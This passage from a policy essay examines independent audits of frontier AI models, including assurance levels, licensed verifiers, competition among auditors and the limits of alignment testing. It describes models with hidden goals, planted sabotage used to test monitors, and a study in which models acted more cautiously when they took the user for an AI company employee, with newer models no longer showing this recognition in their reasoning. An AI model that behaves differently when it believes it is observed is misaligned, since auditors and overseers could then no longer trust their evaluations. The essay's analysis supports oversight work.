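| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General investigates | The published framework and evidence from an investigation | Seek penalties for breaking the framework |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can appoint experts | Documents and the model, including source code | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |

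### Auditing without an agreed method

Some proposals would make outside audits routine before researchers agree on how to test for alignment. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier models. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes a paper in which he and more than 30 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, where outsiders do limited tests with restricted access. Level 4 would give enough assurance to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

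A graded scale suits a field without settled methods because auditors can state how much confidence their work justifies without claiming certainty. An auditor who spends two weeks testing a finished model through the same interface as customers might find many ordinary faults but learn little about whether the developer concealed anything. Readers who saw a level 1 label would know not to expect more. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the same testing could count as an independent evaluation with no such warning.

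However, the levels grade the audit, not the model. Even an auditor with complete access might miss a hidden goal if nobody knows how to find one. A high level would then show that the developer had withheld nothing, which is valuable, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model was safe. The levels would be more informative about misalignment if each also required auditors to report how many planted flaws they found.

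Brundage thinks the market could create demand for audits without a law. Large customers could require them before buying, and insurers could require them before covering a company that relies heavily on AI. An insurer has a good reason to want a strict audit, since it pays if something goes wrong. But that reason applies best to losses a policy can cover, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. If a model contributed to a global catastrophe, the damage would far exceed what any insurer could pay, so the premium would not reflect most of the risk.

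Another approach relies on licensed private bodies. Andrew Freedman and his non-profit Fathom want the government to set safety standards based on outcomes and license independent verification organisations to certify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, contained a version in which the Attorney General would designate the private bodies.

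Private bodies could hire specialists and update their methods faster than a government agency. Because several would compete, each would have a reason to develop better tests. If one repeatedly certified developers that failed to meet the government's standards, it could lose its licence.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition would have the opposite effect. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies also had government approval. But the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once.

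Suppose five licensed bodies certify AI developers, and they require a developer's monitors to catch at least 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of planted sabotage, respectively. A developer whose monitors catch 70% can get a certificate by choosing the first body. If a regulator assigned the body at random, that developer would have a one in five chance of getting a certificate. The regulator could also set the minimum at 95% for every body, though a lenient body might then attract customers by planting sabotage that was easier to catch.

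Scholl accepts that random assignment would discourage leniency, but says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. This may be too pessimistic, because a regulator could test the verification bodies with models that contain planted flaws and assign more work to the bodies that find the most. They would then compete to find flaws rather than to please developers. This would work reasonably well for flaws researchers know how to plant, but much less well for hidden goals unlike any they have created.

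His objection is particularly strong for misalignment because feedback could take so long. The government is supposed to notice a bad verifier when the developers it certified fail to achieve the required outcome. If the required outcome is that no model with a hidden goal commits serious sabotage, years could pass without a failure even if every certificate were worthless. The first clear evidence against a verifier might be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Regulators would have a better chance of removing a lax verifier in time if outcome standards covered things they can test now, such as how well monitors perform.

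Scholl also doubts that independent verifiers would, as Freedman hopes, keep the facts out of politics, and points out that evidence for vaccine safety has not done so. This is a reason to expect arguments over audit results, and equally over assessments by developers and governments.

### Checking conduct and checking alignment

Auditors can already check much of what a developer says it has done, including whether it ran the tests in its framework, whether its monitoring covered the intended traffic, and whether the people who approved a release saw the unfavourable results. Established professions already do similar work. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 examinations of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

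Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance suggests what such a check might find. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in its policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then clarified the rule on timing and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. An outside auditor could have found the same lapses and also asked whether the longer interval was an improvement or just easier to meet.

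In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have established before the release which safeguards were in place and what the proxy tests for autonomy measured. Examining the model or the records would not have settled what OpenAI's rule meant, but the auditor could have reported that the company was relying on a disputed reading. That would have given OpenAI a reason to clarify the rule before the release. A binding interpretation would still have to come from someone with legal authority.

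Checking alignment itself is much harder, because outside auditors have the same unreliable tests as the developer and often less time. CSIS points out that some behaviour appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated interactions, so a short audit may miss it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly examine that role's work.

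A model may behave differently depending on who is auditing it. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. Some older models mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." An evaluator inside a lab who uses an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

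Chiodo recommends sampling what a model does when it doesn't think it's being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real interactions don't help people anticipate new problems. Both points are sound, so an auditor would want to use staged tests as well as samples from real use.

Outsiders can already judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, which is a separate question from conduct or alignment. METR did this when it agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but found the company's argument inadequate. It didn't need a test of alignment to notice that a survey question was badly worded or that a conclusion went beyond the data. Step 4 is therefore wrong if it means that only the developer can judge the evidence. It is more accurate about who has the authority to act on that judgment, since the developer can release the model even if METR or the embedded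 evaluators publish an objection.

Audit reports should keep these questions separate. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor of a frontier model might truthfully confirm that the developer ran every promised test, yet have no reliable way to tell whether the model had a hidden goal. Unless the report stated that limit plainly, a customer or regulator could read it as evidence that the model was aligned.
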